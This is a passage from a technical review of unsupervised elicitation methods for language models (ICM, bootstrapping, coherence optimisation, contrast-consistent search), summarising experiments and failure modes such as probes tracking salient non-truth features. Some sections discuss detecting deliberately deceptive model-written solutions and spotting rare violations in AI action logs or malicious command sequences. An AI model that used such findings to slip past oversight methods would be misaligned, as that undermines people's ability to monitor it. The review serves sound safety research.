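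| Task | Claims for training / testing | Llama 3.1 model | Accuracy without examples | Fine-tuning on ICM labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K verification | 2,560 / 2,971 | 8B | 48% | Level with gold labels |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 / 1,000 | 70B | 60% | Level with gold labels |
| Alpaca preferences | 2,048 / 933 | 70B | 50% | Better than human labels |

The test claims were separate from the ones ICM labelled, so this is stronger evidence than a score on the training questions. The Alpaca comparison is less impressive because one person labelled each human training item, while the test labels came from a vote among four people. ICM also did less well with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, falling moderately short of gold labels on TruthfulQA.

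The researchers found their results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. To test whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked, they made a second set by adding random errors to the gold labels until the accuracy matched ICM's. The ICM labels did substantially better as examples in a prompt.

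Gupta and Joshi's survey found the reverse in reinforcement learning, where labels that repeat the model's own errors do more harm than random ones. The difference may come from how the labels are used. Random errors in a prompt obscure the idea behind the examples, whereas errors that match the model's own understanding do not. In reinforcement learning, repeated training on those matching errors can entrench them.

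Contamination is harder to exclude. Wen and colleagues note that the pretrained models scored close to chance without examples, that the True/False format differs from the original data, and that random rewards do not improve Llama models as they do Qwen. The low initial scores are weak evidence against contamination, since a model that has memorised an answer may fail to use it in an unfamiliar format. Later work, including follow-up experiments mentioned by a commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, casts doubt on how much mutual predictability contributes. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no technique that reliably handles three realistic challenges.

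### Moral judgements and author gender

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four open models. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. On a second benchmark, the gains varied by type of question.

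| Accuracy, without examples → ICM | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the people who annotated the benchmarks. The second benchmark's annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The results suggest that the pretrained models had absorbed such judgements, not that the judgements are right. Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 2,024 items from a collection of 1.7 million because ICM is computationally intensive.

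Wen and colleagues also chose a task on which models do much better than people. They used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as gold labels. Five paid annotators averaged about 60% on 100 test pairs. Their labels for 48 training pairs were only 53.8% accurate, so examples with those labels could teach a model very little. The 20-point gap between ICM and the annotators is well beyond sampling error, since the standard error on 100 pairs is about five points. This result is direct evidence that label search can bring out a skill that the available human supervisors lack.

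### Reward models and assistants

The largest test concerned reward models, which score an assistant's responses to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. In the first version of the work, ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons from Anthropic's production data. An initial reward model was trained on these comparisons and then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model was trained on the full set and scored 75.0% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

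Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons with the other. The reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training and a stronger reward model, won 92% of its comparisons against the assistant trained with human labels.

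The January 2026 revision repeated the experiment with a stronger model, with more mixed results. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with an ICM reward model scored lower on mathematics and code than one trained with human labels.

Tests of the reward models suggest why. Those trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM averaged 69% on RewardBench with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, this was slightly better for the weaker model but worse for the stronger one. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of the benchmark, one of them mathematical. Most reward models were close to chance on these, but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. It evidently learned something from the human labels that ICM could not bring out.

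Human labels lost their advantage when there were few of them. Reward models trained on only 512 human labels did worse than those trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM therefore looks most useful where expert judgement is expensive and the model already has the relevant skill.

### A hidden preference for the sun

To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and in the prompt they asked only which poem was better. ICM with Llama 3.1 70B did no better than chance at picking the poem this person would prefer.

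Labels that follow the sun rule are perfectly consistent, and a model that detected the rule could predict each label from the rest. But labels that follow many other rules are just as consistent, and nothing in the unlabelled poems favours the sun rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only bring out concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning those it readily associates with the task description.

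For an ordinary concept such as correctness, the developer has to hope that the model's most natural reading of the task is the intended one. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' summary of the work, acknowledges that the method gives limited control over the model's behaviour and still needs human input, such as a task description or a set of written principles. It also recommends that people check whether the model has interpreted those principles as intended.

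### Comparison with training on votes and confidence

| | Majority-vote training | Entropy training | ICM | Scalable ICM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What gets a label or score | An answer the model generated | A rollout or its tokens | A supplied claim | A supplied claim |
| Chosen separately or jointly | Separately for each problem | Separately for each problem | Jointly | Jointly, fold by fold |
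| Do weights change during labelling? | Yes, with refreshed labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a label change? | Yes, with a fresh vote | There is no fixed label | Yes, throughout the search | Yes, in every round |
| What blocks trivial solutions | Nothing in the reward itself | Nothing in the reward itself | Consistency rules and a mixed start | Consistency rules and separate folds |
| Main cost | Typically 8 to 64 full rollouts per problem and update | One to several rollouts per problem and update | 2 to 4 iterations per label, each scoring the whole set | One fine-tuning run per fold and one on all the data, every round |

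The original ICM keeps the model's weights fixed, so the standard for judging labels doesn't change either. A wrong label can influence other labels through the prompt, but it can't make the model more likely to produce that label next time. This removes the feedback that causes collapse in majority-vote training, at least until the final fine-tuning. He and colleagues would count mutual predictability as an intrinsic reward because it uses only the model's own probabilities, but the consistency rules come from a person who knows how the claims relate.

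Joint labelling can also correct the model's answer to problem B, where it favours 10 but the correct answer is 12. Suppose the error comes from a misreading that the model confidently marks as False in other claims in the set. With those examples in the prompt, the model may judge 12 correct and 10 incorrect. But if the misreading decides most of the labels, they will support one another and the wrong label on problem B. Errors that follow a common rule can therefore raise the score, while unrelated errors lower it because they are hard to predict from each other. Wilson and colleagues' account of majority-vote training has the same weakness, although there the errors add up in the gradient.

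The scalable variant mixes the two approaches, because it trains the model on its own labels and then uses the trained model to produce new ones. As a safeguard, the model that labels a fold has not trained on that fold during the same round. From the second round on, however, each of these models starts from one that has trained on every claim, including those it will relabel. The production experiment also mixes the approaches, since ICM chose only about 1.5% of the labels and a reward model trained on them supplied the rest, which is ordinary pseudo-labelling.

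### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM as coherence optimisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several methods of improving a model without feedback look for much the same thing. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where each probability is the model's, given the preceding questions and answers. This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. If the model's predictions obeyed the rules of probability exactly, the order of the questions would not matter. Real models satisfy this only approximately.

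In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among four pairs, which combine mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food separately, at 30% against 35% for either alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others, with a coherence of −1.74 bits against −2.51. Choosing each answer separately therefore misses the most coherent set.

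Unlike coherence, ICM's mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, not only the earlier ones. In this example both measures are higher for mayonnaise, since each mayonnaise answer is certain given the other. But suppose 1% of people always put truffle sauce on both foods and nobody puts it on only one. Truffle on both then has the same perfect mutual predictability as mayonnaise on both, but its coherence is only −6.64 bits. Mutual predictability depends on how well each answer can be predicted from the others, regardless of how plausible the set was to begin with, which helps explain why odd but uniform labellings can score highly.

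To find coherent sets of answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others. In the long run, the sampler visits each set with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), so a large β concentrates it on the most coherent sets. The proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes, and a large β can leave the sampler stuck for a long time.

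In this account, debate is the case with two questions: why a proposition is right and why it is wrong. Each side rewrites its argument in response to the other's, which is equivalent to Gibbs sampling if the sides take turns. If both rewrite at once, each replying to the other's previous argument, their current arguments belong to two separate chains and need not be consistent with each other. This form of debate also has no judge, although a judge is central to many proposals for supervising AI by debate.

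In bootstrapping, the model answers questions one after another with its own earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. This matches sampling by coherence exactly at β = 1 and approximately when β is close to 1. It is a poor approximation at large β, where Gibbs sampling would concentrate on the most coherent sets of labels.

### The main theorem and its assumption

The theorem covers a learner that has some gold labels and many unlabelled questions. The learner picks the set of answers that does best on the gold labels after a penalty for description length, the number of bits needed to encode the set under some prior distribution. A set with probability 1/8 takes three bits, so the penalty favours coherent sets. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting accuracy and show that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the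 distribution that produces the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available. (The published bound has the wrong sign on an entropy term, but that term does not depend on the prior, so the conclusion stands.)

The method therefore depends on the pretrained model approximating the source of true answers well. If a misconception makes a false set of answers more probable than the true one, maximising coherence leads to the false set. Qiu and colleagues say that the true set must be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Their guarantee requires this condition, but the search looks for the most coherent set, so the true set must also be more coherent than every false set.

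The theorem also offers little practical assurance. It requires a failure probability δ so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length of the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 claims and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so the correct set takes 152 bits to describe. If "much larger" means ten times, the bound subtracts √(2 × 1,520/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of gold labels. This is at least 1, which makes the guarantee empty, unless N is above 3,040, about three times the number of claims.

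ICM uses no gold labels. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already encodes what it learned from its training data, so maximising coherence alone may amount to the same thing. This is a conjecture, which they support with a heuristic argument. They also stress that the method with the best lower bound need not be the best method, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties. The theory gives a reason to use a pretrained model to measure coherence and identifies when that should fail, but it does not establish that the labels will be right.

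### Small tests of the theory

Qiu and colleagues tested Gibbs sampling on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 40 rounds, the model re-answered some of 100 questions, with its earlier answers to the rest in the prompt. Sampling sometimes collapsed when it relied only on the latest answers, so they drew half of the new answers using the first round's prompt. On 200 other questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for this model with different prompts, so the method may mainly have made up for a low starting score.

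In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it processed each solution separately. But the honest solutions made each other more predictable, so measuring coherence within a group distinguished them from the deceptive ones, which judging each solution separately had failed to do. It is unclear whether this would work when a model deceives without being asked to.

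In the last test, coherence rose in an unwanted way. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly. Two other set-ups gave results in the same direction, but less consistently.

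## Where label search and self-labelling fail

ICM combines several techniques, and its results alone do not show which of them matter. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods without the search for mutual predictability, using the same datasets and similar settings.

### Simple methods that come close to ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues tried four ingredients, alone and in combination:

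- **Random examples.** The prompt contains a few claims with random labels, half True and half False. They show the model the format and topic of the task but not which claims are right.
- **Bootstrapping.** The model labels some claims without examples. Those labels become the examples in the prompt for the next group of claims, and so on.
- **Confident bootstrapping.** Only the most confident predictions become examples.
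- **Enforced consistency.** Where claims contradict each other, the one with the highest score for being true keeps the label True, and the others become False.

Enforcing consistency can help a lot when a model tends to answer True. Suppose it gives "A is better than B" a 90% probability of being true and "B is better than A" 70%. If the model labels them separately, it marks both True, and one label must be wrong. With consistency enforced, it marks only the more probable claim True, so both labels are right if the model ranks the two claims correctly.

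On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of what it achieved with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K, four random examples raised accuracy by about ten points to 61%, and adding more did not help. With 16 gold-labelled examples, accuracy reached 68%. Bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to close much of that gap. Selecting confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after more rounds.

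For two of the methods, the table gives the share of the gap between the untrained model and gold labels that each one closed. The ranges span the datasets.

| Source of the labels | As examples in a prompt | For fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca and GSM8K, even fine-tuning on predictions made without any examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on gold labels, provided consistency was enforced. Enforcing consistency was not enough on TruthfulQA.

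The comparison with ICM is not entirely fair, because the ICM scores come from Wen and colleagues' experiments, which used prompts ending in a space. Llama models are rarely trained on a space followed by a separate word, so they predict a number there. Given "The capital of France is" with a trailing space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy, especially with random examples, so ICM might also do better with the corrected prompt.

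The result on author gender looks weaker in this light. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy without examples and 80% with gold labels or ICM, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without examples and 78% with gold labels. The model still far outperforms the human annotators, but a search is hardly necessary for that.

### Does coherence still matter?

These experiments show that a model can get good labels without explicitly searching for mutual predictability. Coherence may still matter, because bootstrapping also predicts each label from others, which tends to make the labels mutually predictable. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* used ICM to generate examples of particular groups' values and found that, among equally accurate sets of examples, the more coherent ones generalised substantially better. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that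 ICM labels worked better in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors.

A calculation by Qiu and colleagues suggests why a cheap method may be enough. The difference between mutual predictability and their measure of coherence is

Σₙ [log₂ P(yₙ | all other labels) − log₂ P(yₙ | earlier labels)]

Each term is the change in a label's log-probability when the model also sees the labels that come later. If the claims depend only weakly on each other, a limited number of examples gives the model nearly all the information the rest of the set could, and most of the terms are close to zero. Consistent with this, Shrivastava and colleagues found that extra rounds of bootstrapping, or more examples in the final prompt, added at most one or two points.

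In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post, another person replicating the method also reported that consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability. They gave some of the credit to the words that name the concept in the prompt, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness".

### Gold labels inside the consistency rules

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rules use information from the gold labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they differ. Shrivastava and colleagues adopted this rule from Wen and colleagues to make the results comparable, but warn that it can leak the answers.

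One of their examples is the question of which city is the biggest in Europe that does not host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all with the same gold label. London, Rome and Moscow are capitals, so a model that recognises any of them as wrong must also mark Saint Petersburg as wrong, even if it knows nothing about that city. The rule also makes the all-True labelling less plausible, since four different cities can't all be the biggest.

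For each question, then, the method only has to choose which of two groups of answers is correct, and someone with the gold labels has already formed the groups. Wen and colleagues reran their method on files without labels, but this would not remove the leak if the files still contained the groups. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem, because a program can check whether two numbers differ or two comparisons are opposites without the correct answer.

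### A failed reproduction and the cost of the search

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM itself, using the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. Reporting the peak accuracy would be misleading, because finding the peak requires gold labels.

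Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as in their own experiments, and other researchers reported similar trouble to Shrivastava and colleagues. ICM's developers have not publicly explained the failure. In the listed forum comments, Wen argues that unsupervised elicitation can scale to tasks beyond human ability, but does not discuss the failure. Alizadeh and colleagues obtained good labels for moral questions with four open models, so the failure is not universal. But it shows that a search can lose good labels even though the model's weights never change.

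Computation time is another obstacle. Because ICM rescores the whole set at every step, labelling n claims takes at least n²/2 predictions, which is about 33,000 for 256 claims and 500,000 for 1,000. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping takes time proportional to n. It labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32. Splitting a dataset into batches would keep ICM's computation time proportional to the dataset's size, but labels could then support or correct each other only within a batch.

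### Larger training sets

GSM8K and Alpaca provide more than ten times as many claims as the 2,000 to 2,600 that Wen and colleagues used, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000 claims. Accuracy with gold labels was about ten points higher than on the small sets. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some runs fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

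The model probably fails to improve because it is limited by what it already knows. A few thousand gold labels may mainly bring out a skill it already has, but it can also learn something new from 30,000, which it cannot do from its own labels. Wen and colleagues saw a similar gap with Claude 4 Sonnet. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger sets, so we don't know whether it would reach the same limit.

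The drops to near-chance accuracy have a different cause. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model labels 512 claims, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated weights, so an early error can spread to later labels. When the researchers instead generated all the labels once and kept them fixed, accuracy no longer fell. Reinforcement learning with a refreshed majority vote also uses the updated model to label its own training data.

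The number of rounds may matter more than the number of claims. Three passes through 2,048 claims take 12 rounds of labelling and training, while a single pass through 30,000 takes about 59. Running the small sets for as many rounds as the large one would separate the two effects.

Fixed labels also have drawbacks. On the small sets, labels made without examples but with enforced consistency worked significantly better when the model refreshed them during training. On the large sets, fixed labels from the better methods prevented the fall, but the results were no better than on the small sets. Majority-vote training involves a similar trade-off.

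### Contrast-consistent search

All these experiments used favourable data, in which true and false claims were about equally common, every claim had a definite label, and no other feature stood out more than correctness. On other data, a search for consistent labels might find something other than the truth. Researchers studied this risk before ICM, first with a method that examines the network's internals.

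Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text:

1. Write each yes–no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself.
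3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
4. Choose the probe that minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both probabilities are one half. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a model are likely to.

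Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. To test misleading prompts, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

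The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so the researchers used whichever reading scored better on the test. They also balanced the labels in every dataset.

### Any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking the truth. Let h be any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss even when h is unrelated to which answer is correct.

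The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe. A simple probe can only detect properties that the activations represent in a simple form, and many properties won't be represented that way. Which property the probe detects depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was meant to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character named Alice about whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion.

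In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her opinion about the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, matched Alice's wrong answers on companies and were accurate on everything else. On TruthfulQA, accuracy depended on whether the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally.

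The consistency term also seems to contribute little. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' separate accuracies would explain.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to share the problem. Extra consistency rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a capable model can also represent the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people or fictional characters, which can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They concede that their probes may have tracked only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's beliefs.

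The objection also applies to ICM, as the hidden preference for poems about the sun shows. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods reward a clear separation between two groups of claims. Neither method requires one group to be true and the other false.

### Features more salient than the truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on data that lacks the usual advantages. It applied bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of probe, including CCS and PCA, to Llama 3.1 models. It did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so the results apply to ICM only by analogy.

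In the first test, the model compared two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong. The prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement with the professor is the most salient of these features to the model, and therefore the easiest for an unsupervised method to find instead of correctness.

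In other tests, the competing feature occurred naturally in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method still sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy. When prompted to identify sexually explicit comments from news sites, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting avoided this mistake on the comments but not on LIAR.

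*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes, as a remedy, sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from its members. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems that included the professor's opinion and saw no appreciable improvement.

### Unbalanced data

In many applications, nearly all the examples belong to one class. Someone looking for rare violations in a large record of an AI system's actions can't supply as many violations as acceptable actions, and without gold labels may not know what proportion of the actions are violations.

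Canavan and colleagues explain that, for probes like CCS, the difficulty comes from subtracting averages. Suppose the activations contain a truth signal that is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and a share q of the claims is correct. The average signal is then 2q − 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and 1 − 2q for texts ending in "No". After these averages are subtracted, the difference between a claim's "Yes" and "No" versions is 4(1 − q) if the claim is correct and −4q if it is incorrect.

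| Share of correct claims, q | Difference for a correct claim | Difference for an incorrect claim | Variance across the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

When the claims are all correct, the training data contains none of the signal, so a probe has to find some other feature. The same should happen when they are all incorrect.

The GSM8K experiment confirmed only half of this. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, but as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look to the model, so some of the truth signal remains after the subtraction.

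Bootstrapping also assumes balanced labels. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, half the examples in each prompt are labelled True and half False, so if every claim in the set is correct, every False label is wrong.

Results were worse on more realistic data. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Scores were already low with balanced data, partly because features such as length interfered with the methods.

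### Questions without a definite answer

A useful method should also indicate uncertainty where the model has no basis for an answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, for instance on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

They measured relative confidence, the share of the variance in the mixed scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

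relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G stands for the scores on GSM8K solutions and X for the scores on an equal mixture of those solutions and opinions. The ideal value is close to 1, and the value is 0.5 if opinions and solutions have identical score distributions. Every method without gold labels for the task had a value below 0.6. If opinions and solutions have the same average score, a value below 0.6 means that the scores for opinions are spread at least 82% as widely as those for solutions.

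CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of right answers from wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapped prompting still ranked the mathematical solutions well, so a test on those alone would have missed this failure.

The mixture is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and its claims are unusually easy to separate by source. A fairer test would use research questions, including some too hard for the model.

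### Several predictors and easy labelled tasks

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may be the second or tenth most salient. Canavan and colleagues tried to exploit this by combining 128 or 256 probes. One version reversed a probe before adding it if it disagreed with the current combination on more than half the claims. Another gave more weight to probes that did well at comparing the sizes of two numbers, an easy task with known answers.

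Only combinations of PCA probes followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, and they did not help with the comments from news sites. Weighting by agreement fails when most of the probes detect the same unwanted feature, because they will agree on that feature. A majority vote over rollouts fails on problem B in the same way.

The easy task can also supply the training labels directly. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on number comparisons ranked the command sequences well, scoring 0.87. Because it was not trained on the command sequences, their balance could not affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached on balanced data. Adding the CCS loss on the unlabelled task to the loss on number comparisons did not reliably solve the problems either. In the discussion under Shrivastava and colleagues' post, a commenter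 warns that training on easy examples works less well when the hard ones differ too much from them.

### Failures in common and failures of one method

Some of these problems also affect training on votes or confidence, while others come from having to find out what the labels should mean. In majority-vote training, a mathematics problem states which quantity to find and the vote compares proposed values of it, so political leaning can't take the place of correctness. A remark about a professor's answer could still mislead the vote if it drew most rollouts to the same wrong number. Voting also needs no balance between true and false claims, because it compares answers only within each problem. But it always produces a winner, even when a question has no definite answer, and repeated training would make the model more certain of that winner.

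| Failure | Training on votes or confidence | Label search and bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One misconception decides many labels | Yes, the errors add up in the updates | Yes, the wrong labels support each other |
| The same answer or label for everything | Yes, it earns the full reward for agreement | Yes, unless the consistency rules exclude it |
| No sign of when results begin to get worse | Yes | Yes, as on Alpaca |
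| No gain where the model lacks the skill | Yes | Yes |
| An isolated wrong majority on one problem | Yes | Other labels may correct it |
| Trained weights make later labels worse | Yes, with refreshed labels | Only if the model retrains between rounds |
| Responses that become too short or repetitive | Yes, with some confidence rewards | No, the claims are fixed |
| Labels that follow a different concept | Rare when the problem defines the answer | Yes |
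| Gold labels leaking through consistency rules | No | Yes, on TruthfulQA |

The failures these methods share are hard to notice because the quantity being maximised stays high. Canavan and colleagues warn that this matters most where no gold labels exist, for example if someone used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. They recommend testing new methods on data that includes these difficulties, since good results on GSM8K or standard preference data are weak evidence that a method can handle them.
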